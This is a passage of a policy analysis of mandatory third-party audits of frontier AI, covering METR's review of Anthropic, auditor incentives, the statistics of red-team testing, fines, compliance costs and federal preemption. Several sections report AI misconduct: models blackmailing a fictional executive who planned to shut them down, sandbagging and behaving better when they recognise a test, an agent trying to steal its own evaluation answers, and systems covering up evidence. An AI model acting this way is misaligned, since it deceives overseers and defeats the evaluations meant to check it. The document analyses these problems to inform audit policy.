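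METR also read the public and private versions of the August report. It found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public report might have been incomplete or too cautious rather than dishonest. But under a law like California's, which requires companies to publish their own assessments, the understatement would probably have gone uncorrected. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the assessment, saying that, in her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

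Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what is speeding up Anthropic's AI development would show other developers how to do the same and so make the risk worse.

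McCandlish has a point, since this is one of the few subjects on which publishing the evidence could be dangerous. But the public has to trust METR more than METR considers ideal, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret some of the data. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic could let a second evaluator or a government office read the full version without publishing it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena it.

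Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The main finding, that its models are improving twice as fast, is alarming to safety researchers but may appeal to investors, so it is a weak test of how the company would handle bad news from an outsider. The finding about the August report is a better test, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

Anthropic has since offered better terms. In October it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. No other evaluator has this status. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers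 employee-level access* reports that at the lowest of the company's three tiers, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio still need permission to publish. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably withdraw the access after a report it disliked.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for its work, which avoids the most familiar conflict of interest, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Donors are unlikely to fund every audit a law requires, and in most schemes the company chooses and pays its auditor. The best evidence on how much that matters comes from the experiment in Gujarat, where the regulator chose and paid some factories' auditors and re-checked part of their work.

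The state already required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit from an auditor they hired. Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, about half of which kept this old system. In the second year, the regulator also paid auditors under the new system more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Emissions fell modestly on average, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

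A second engineer can check a chimney's emissions by measuring them again the next day. Two AI evaluators can similarly rerun the same hacking test, but no comparable measurement can settle a disagreement about whether a safeguard is good enough. Evidence from emissions audits therefore applies best to the factual parts of an AI audit, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported.

Recent AI laws and bills adopt little of this design. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act have companies choose and pay their own compliance auditors. The FRONTIER Act does allow repeat assessments of a verifier's work, and in the EU the Commission will assign the assessor for a few kinds of system. Random repeat checks would probably be the easiest feature to add, because companies could still choose their auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and their third level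 requires the money to come from someone other than the company.

### What a clean result means

If an evaluator gets a model to write a working attack on a power grid, that shows the model has the ability. If the evaluator fails, the result shows only that this evaluator did not manage it with the tools and time available. Someone with a better method may succeed a month later. Brundage and colleagues therefore word the sample conclusion for their first level carefully. It says that a three-week evaluation found "no evidence" that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which is a much weaker claim than saying that it can't.

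Tests can also become too easy. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low" in its August report, but with less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the test can't show how much better the next one is.

Other evaluations make a model look worse than it is. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised research on "scheming", which tests whether a model deceives or works against its users, because many of the studies relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions, as reported in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In the best-known example, Anthropic's researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional man who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. The models sometimes tried to blackmail him. The researchers had set out to produce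 that behaviour and kept removing the alternatives, for instance by telling the model that the chief executive was unreachable on a plane. They defend this as a way to find out what a model might do, but it doesn't show how often a model would do it in an ordinary office.

### Three hundred failed attacks on Larkfield's safeguards

Suppose Larkfield strengthens its safeguards after the borderline hacking result and hires an evaluator to attack them. The evaluator makes 300 attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and the safeguards block every one. Larkfield wants to announce that the safeguards don't fail.

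If safeguards hold on every attempt in an evaluation, the result puts an upper bound on their failure rate but does not show that the rate is zero. If the safeguards fail with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that they hold n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is about 5%. A failure rate above 1% would make 300 attempts without a failure even less likely, so 1% is called the 95% upper bound. For other values of n, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of roughly 3/n.

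A rate of 1% may still be too high. If criminals made 50,000 attempts, as many as 500 could succeed. To lower the bound to one in a million, the evaluator would need to make three million attempts with no successes. One success in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. If the 300 attempts are ten tricks, each worded 30 ways, and the wordings of a trick tend to succeed or fail together, the evaluator has learned about as much as from ten attempts. The upper bound is then about 26%.

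The evaluator's attempts are also not a random sample of what attackers will do. Attackers study each refusal, change their approach and share whatever works. The model's failure rate on a shared trick could then be close to 100% until Larkfield fixes it. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings. The formula also counts all failures equally, whether the model explains a well-known bug or helps to shut down a hospital.

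In an audit report, "no failures in 300 attempts" means little unless the auditor also explains who attacked the model, which version they attacked and how varied their attempts were.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may recognise that it is being evaluated, for instance because the company in the scenario has an implausible name or the files are too tidy. Without its developer arranging it, the model can then behave better than it normally would, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call "sandbagging".

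Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and this has already stopped an outside evaluator from reaching a conclusion. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, had a few days to test early versions. According to Anthropic's report on the model, Apollo found no new evidence of serious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was probably in a test. Apollo decided that it could learn little without substantial further experiments and gave no formal assessment. That was responsible, but an auditor with a legal deadline and a paying client might find it harder to withhold an assessment.

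The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to steal the answers to its own evaluation. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour and recommended protecting monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

Test recognition undermines the calculation for Larkfield too. Suppose the model recognises 270 of the 300 attempts as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 are evidence of how it treats real users, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 10%. In practice the problem is worse, because the evaluator can't be sure which attempts the model recognised. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help much.

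More access helps an evaluator deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. An evaluator who can read the model's reasoning can look for remarks about testing, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. With company records, the evaluator can build tests from real tasks, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary use. With access to the model's workings, researchers can try to suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and in some cases the model then misbehaved somewhat more. A law that guarantees auditors only the ability to query the model and read documents would rule out this last method.

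### Is the science too young for a mandate?

Critics of mandatory evaluation can cite strong criticism of current testing. José Orallo, a Cambridge researcher who has worked on evaluating machine learning, told Transformer that AI evaluation is "in disarray". David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited the UK institute's criticisms as proof that evaluations rest on a flawed method designed to grab headlines. If the tests are this weak, a law that requires them could give bad tests official approval. Companies would train their models to pass, and the public would be reassured without good reason.

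The usual reply is that evaluation methods will improve once someone has to pay for them. Brundage and colleagues point out that leaders of the American aviation industry campaigned for the federal safety law of 1926 because they thought aircraft would not sell well without it. Nobody knew how to certify a modern airliner then, and the standards became stricter after later crashes. Orallo contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which states that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. A critic of today's evaluations can evidently still want auditors to have more access.

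But demand alone doesn't guarantee better methods. The Digital Services Act created a market for auditing online platforms, and the accounting firms that won most of the work largely checked paperwork. Companies that must buy an audit have no particular reason to pay for a more searching one. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States set up for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. They think directly requiring audits would be useful if market pressure proves too weak, but could burden companies without making anyone safer. As a middle course, governments could require audits of the AI they buy for hospitals and defence.

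The objection that the science of evaluation is immature is much stronger against some mandates than others. Nobody can yet certify that a frontier model is safe, so a law that demanded such a certificate would produce either no certificates or worthless ones. But to find that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration, METR needed the company's data, time and some independence, not a mature science of evaluation. The same is true of checking whether a company ran the tests it described, left out bad results or fixed a known hole in its safeguards. Legislators could require these checks now and ask auditors to state how confident they are in everything else.

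### Who could do the work

No official count of qualified evaluators seems to exist, and "qualified" has no settled meaning for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues ask companies and donors to fund regular public estimates of auditing capacity, which suggests that nobody has a good one. They report that only a few evaluators get early or privileged access to models. The best-known are METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, and the British and American government institutes. Large accounting firms could add hundreds of people who can run an audit, but few of them would know how to attack a model.

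METR's work shows how much a small team can do and how few outside evaluators there are. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI with a similar result. METR has also tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single report, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

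METR has more trouble finding skilled people than raising money. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, seven times what Congress appropriated for CAISI for a year, though the commitments may cover several years. Embedding a team the size of METR's at Anthropic in each of ten companies would take 60 experts, who could probably earn far more by working for the companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting academics and graduate students, accrediting auditors in specialities such as biosecurity, and protecting honest evaluators from lawsuits. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, which would improve independence but leave fewer people available in the short run.

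A shortage of evaluators also makes it hard to repeat an evaluation. In Gujarat, the regulator could send a second engineer to the same chimney. To repeat METR's assessment of Anthropic, a second team would need comparable expertise, months of free time and permission to see the same confidential data, and no such team has yet examined that data.

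## Penalties, costs and competition

Outside evaluation takes money and time, and a company that could save both by breaking the law will weigh the saving against the penalty it expects. In a simple model of that decision, the company tests thoroughly if

C + D < p × (F + L)

C is the cost of testing and D is what the company loses by launching later. If it skips the test, p is the chance that somebody catches it, F is the fine, and L is the other costs of getting caught, such as lost customers and lawsuits.

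Suppose Larkfield promises in its safety framework to get outside testing whenever a result is borderline, and state law obliges it to follow the framework. The testing would cost $5 million and delay the launch by 30 days. Larkfield earns about $11 million a day and expects the new model to add a tenth to that, so the delay would cost about $33 million, bringing the total cost of keeping the promise to about $38 million. The $33 million is on the high side, because revenue isn't profit and some customers would buy a month later.

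Illinois can fine Larkfield $1 million for a first violation, which would not be enough to make testing worthwhile even if the state caught every offender. If Larkfield thinks it has a 10% chance of getting caught, F and L together must exceed $380 million before testing pays. If the chance is 50%, they must exceed only $76 million. A yearly audit that raised the chance from 10% to 50% would deter Larkfield as much as penalties five times as large. This is probably the best economic argument for the Illinois law, because its fines are small but its auditors will read documents that no other outsider sees.

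The model only covers conduct that the law forbids. If Larkfield had promised nothing in its framework, it could legally skip the test and F would be zero. The model also leaves out motives other than money. OpenAI shelved a flagship model in September 2026, although California's highest fine is only $1 million per violation. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) adds that OpenAI paused some training after an internal model got limited access to the internet that month.

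### A rival that may not wait

Now suppose a rival is about to launch a similar model, and whichever company launches first takes customers worth $80 million from the other. The table shows Larkfield's gain or loss in millions of dollars, before any penalty.

| | The rival tests | The rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield tests | −38 | −118 |
| Larkfield skips the test | +80 | 0 |

Competition has raised D from $33 million to $113 million. Larkfield is now $118 million better off if it skips the test, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both will probably skip it.

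If a law binds both companies and Larkfield trusts its rival to test, testing costs Larkfield $38 million instead of $118 million, because neither company gains a lead over the other. A company might therefore want a mandate even if it could already run the tests voluntarily.

But under the mandate, Larkfield would still gain $118 million by skipping the test while its rival waited, so the expected penalty has to be larger than that to deter cheating. With a 50% chance of getting caught, F and L together would have to exceed $236 million.

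Legislators can raise the penalty or make cheating easier to detect. Everyone can see a launch, so a ban on releasing a model before an outside evaluator has filed a report would be much easier to enforce than a duty to test "thoroughly". None of the three state laws contains such a ban. A mandate does little about rivals it can't reach, such as a foreign company whose model Americans can download.

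### Fines measured in minutes

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. That is about $185 million a day. The table shows how long the company would take, at that rate, to take in the amount of the highest fine under each law or bill.

| Law or bill | Highest fine | Anthropic's time to earn it |
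|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| Illinois and New York | $3 million for a repeated violation | 23 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, breaking the reporting, audit or verification duties | $1 million per violation per day | 8 minutes of each day |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 78 minutes of each day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order | $20 million a day | 2.6 hours of each day |

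Under the FRONTIER Act, one continuing violation would cost Anthropic about half a percent of its revenue for as long as it lasted.

Comparing fines with revenue understates their burden on Anthropic, which had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. But even the $3 million fine is only about half a percent of that loss.

The European Union can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or about 11 days of revenue for a company with steady sales. Anthropic is growing so fast that the maximum fine would equal far fewer days of its current revenue. Its filing implies revenue of roughly $4 billion to $5 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $120 million to $150 million, which is less than one day's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

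### Losses beyond a single fine

A company that committed ten violations at once in Illinois could owe up to $28 million, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives, each day of a violation counts separately, so three violations that each lasted 100 days could cost $300 million. That is less than two days of revenue for Anthropic and nearly a month of revenue for Larkfield.

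Under the federal bill, the Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction ordering a company to comply. For a missing audit, the injunction would probably just require the company to hire an auditor. But the bill forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model without a current registration statement. The fine for not having one is only $10,000 a day, whereas an order to stop operating could cost Anthropic $185 million a day, so the company would presumably file the statement promptly.

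State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and bring their own cases for federal fines, which should make violations more likely to be caught. However, a federal case would pause a state's case on any violations that both covered, so an administration friendly to a company could use a federal case to delay the state's.

The Illinois act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, doesn't let private citizens sue under it, but it preserves their rights under other laws. A hospital that lost money in an attack could still sue for negligence and use a critical audit report as evidence.

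Lost business could cost more than any of the American fines. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September, according to Financial Express. If a damning audit drove away 25 of them, Anthropic would lose at least $250 million a year in revenue, more than 80 times the top Illinois fine. Customers can respond to an audit only if they learn what the auditor found, which is a good reason to limit redactions.

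Another option is to require companies to buy insurance, so that they pay for risk before anything goes wrong. Lorica finds the idea interesting but doubts that insurers could set a price with so little historical data.

### What an audit might cost

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a useful precedent because it made American listed companies hire outside auditors to check the controls on their financial reporting. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates them, expected compliance to cost each company an average of $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee. In 2005, Financial Executives International surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of about $5 billion and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. About $1.3 million of that was the auditor's fee, and most of the rest was staff time and other outside help.

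The survey may overstate the costs, because it came from an association of the executives who had to comply and relied on what they reported. But the official estimate was clearly too low. Later surveys found that costs fell as companies got used to the work, and even the first-year figure was less than 0.1% of revenue.

Frontier AI audits need scarcer specialists. If ten of them worked for three months at $1 million a year each, the audit would cost $2.5 million. If the company spent twice that on its own work, roughly the Sarbanes-Oxley ratio, the total would be $7.5 million. That is about an hour of Anthropic's revenue, or 1.5% of yearly revenue for a company just above Illinois's $500 million threshold. These figures are illustrative, but the total would have to be at least 20 times higher to equal a full day of Anthropic's revenue.

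Some figures in the political debate are much larger. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and CCIA's members would benefit from the policy. Because the estimate covers state AI laws in general, it is of almost no use for estimating the cost of auditing a handful of developers.

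A similar dispute arose over the EU's AI Act in 2021. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, the institute that had helped the European Commission estimate the costs, objected that the think tank had misused their figures. They said the highest figure, 17% of a company's AI spending, applied only to high-risk systems at companies that had none of the required procedures.

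### Who is exempt, and what happens as they grow

Opponents of mandates often argue that large companies can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small rival. American legislators tried to avoid this by using thresholds to limit which companies are covered. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the act covers only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

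Illinois doesn't require a start-up that trains a frontier model to have an audit until its revenue passes $500 million. The FRONTIER Act requires one only if the company has more than $50 million of revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over 36 months. Both laws count affiliates towards these thresholds, so a small laboratory that a technology giant controls isn't exempt. Below the thresholds, the audit clauses favour newcomers, because only their larger rivals have to pay for audits.

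A growing company must hire an auditor soon after it crosses a threshold. In Illinois, the threshold applies to revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million during 2028 qualifies in January 2029 and then has 90 days to hire an auditor. Under the federal bill, companies can qualify on the first day of any month and also have 90 days. A company that had just reached the federal bill's lower tier might earn about $17 million a year, and a $7.5 million audit would take almost half of that. But the company would also be spending more than $300 million a year on AI, so the audit is unlikely to determine whether it survives.

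The federal bill's fines are harder on small companies than its audits are. In the three states, only large developers face fines for breaking the safety duties. The FRONTIER Act requires frontier developers of any size to publish a report with each new model, and the maximum fine is $1 million a day for all of them. For a company that earned $50 million over three years, that is about 22 times its daily revenue. A court could impose less, but the bill does not tell it to consider the company's size. Congress could cap the fine at a percentage of revenue for small companies.

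A shortage of assessors could also favour established companies. The federal duty to hire a verifier begins only after the government has licensed one that can take on a client, but the bill makes no exception for a later shortage. A growing developer that reached the top tier after its older rivals had booked every verifier would have 90 days to find one and could then owe up to $1 million a day. The EU's code of practice excuses a company that searched early but found no assessor, and Congress could copy that exception.

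A shortage of auditors would not by itself delay a launch in Illinois or under the FRONTIER Act, because neither requires an audit before release. A shortage would cause delays under a law that required approval first, and a company with a long-standing verifier might then launch on time while a newcomer waited. The Government Accountability Office would have to look for barriers to entry for new verifiers, but not for new AI companies, in its yearly report on the verifiers.

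Outside assessment can also help newcomers. A hospital may trust a famous company without seeing any evidence, but an unknown company needs a way to show that its model is safe. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, thinks credible independent assessments could help technology buyers compare models. But he worries about repeating the mistake of the credit rating agencies, and would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, a long-established tester of product safety.

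### Why the companies support audits

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois audit. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, also endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI had never before backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, though it supported only parts of the bill.

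Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer and its models, and would report certain imminent risks within 72 hours.

Both companies already pay for a good deal of testing, so a mandate would mostly impose new costs on rivals that do less. Audits are also cheap for the two companies. Many of their staff are sincerely worried about AI, and a common rule would let the companies be careful without falling behind. They have another reason to support a mandate, since the July text of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

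David Sacks criticized Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry. He is right that fixed costs hurt small companies most, but that objection doesn't fit the audit clauses. Most small custom models use far less computing power than the thresholds, and the companies asking for audits would be the first to pay for them.

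Anthropic's own threshold gives Sacks a better argument. The June framework behind its draft would cover a developer of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The budget test would bring in a well-funded laboratory with no sales, the kind of newcomer that might overtake Anthropic. But such a laboratory could also build a dangerous model, so the threshold is easy to defend on safety grounds.

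The limits on government power in Anthropic's draft are more suspicious. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could suspend a model. A company might reasonably want such protection after June's export controls, but it could also be offering cheap audits in return for weak enforcement. Amodei has since asked for broader blocking powers and for letting states go further, which counts against that suspicion if Anthropic lobbies for these changes.

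Trade groups are more divided. TechNet objected that the Illinois audits would be too subjective. Hendrix reports that two other groups, representing software and information technology companies, supported the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

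CCIA has concentrated on state laws. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but the governor signed it. Many members of trade groups like this will never train a frontier model, and they probably care more about one national rulebook than about who audits developers such as Anthropic. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, sees support for outside audits from both large developers and safety advocates. The provision displacing state laws has drawn the most opposition.

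### Section 9, as a ceiling and as a floor

Preemption is when Congress displaces state laws. A federal "ceiling" stops states from setting stricter rules than the federal law, while a "floor" lets them.

The technology industry has lost several fights over state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. The June 2026 discussion draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the block.

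Section 9 of the July text of the FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases.

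The word "new" is ambiguous. Illinois could argue that an obligation it passed before Congress acted isn't new. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said in July that the clause was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, but a court doesn't have to follow a sponsor's summary.

Section 9 would also bar states from regulating catastrophic risks from any AI model, although the federal duties apply only to models above 10^26 operations. If a smaller model became dangerous, no state could require an audit of its developer, and federal law wouldn't require one either. The gap could grow, because the government can raise the federal thresholds but not lower them.

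Section 9 has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework. California's requirement to have one could therefore end as much as a year before the federal requirement began.

Trahan's November redraft would turn section 9 into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive.

### What each version would do to the Illinois audit

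If Congress passed the July text in early 2027, it would probably end the Illinois audit requirement before any audit had taken place. Large developers would have until early 2028 to hire a federal compliance auditor, slightly later than Illinois requires. That auditor could interview staff, fines would be higher, and the Illinois Attorney General could opt in to enforce the federal law. But Illinois would lose the audit of a company's public statements and model reports, along with the power to require something stricter later. That power matters more than any difference between the two audits for a state like California, whose governor now wants independent testing throughout a model's development and use.

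Under a floor, a court would have to decide whether the Illinois audit is "more protective". It covers more of what a company does, but it gives auditors less access and carries lower fines. If the court compared the laws clause by clause, Illinois could probably keep its wider scope. If it compared the laws as wholes, it might find the Illinois law weaker and strike down the entire audit requirement. The final text should specify which comparison to make.

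A company could avoid double audits by using the Illinois act's option to comply with a suitable federal law instead, but the FRONTIER Act might not qualify unless Congress added incident reporting to its audit. If a company using this option broke the federal rules, it would also violate the Illinois act and could face fines from both governments.

Without an arrangement like this, a floor could become expensive if many states required their own audits. Ten audits at $7.5 million each would cost Anthropic about ten hours of revenue, but a company earning $500 million a year would spend 15% of its revenue on them. Most of the work would overlap, so states could cut that cost sharply by accepting one another's audits.
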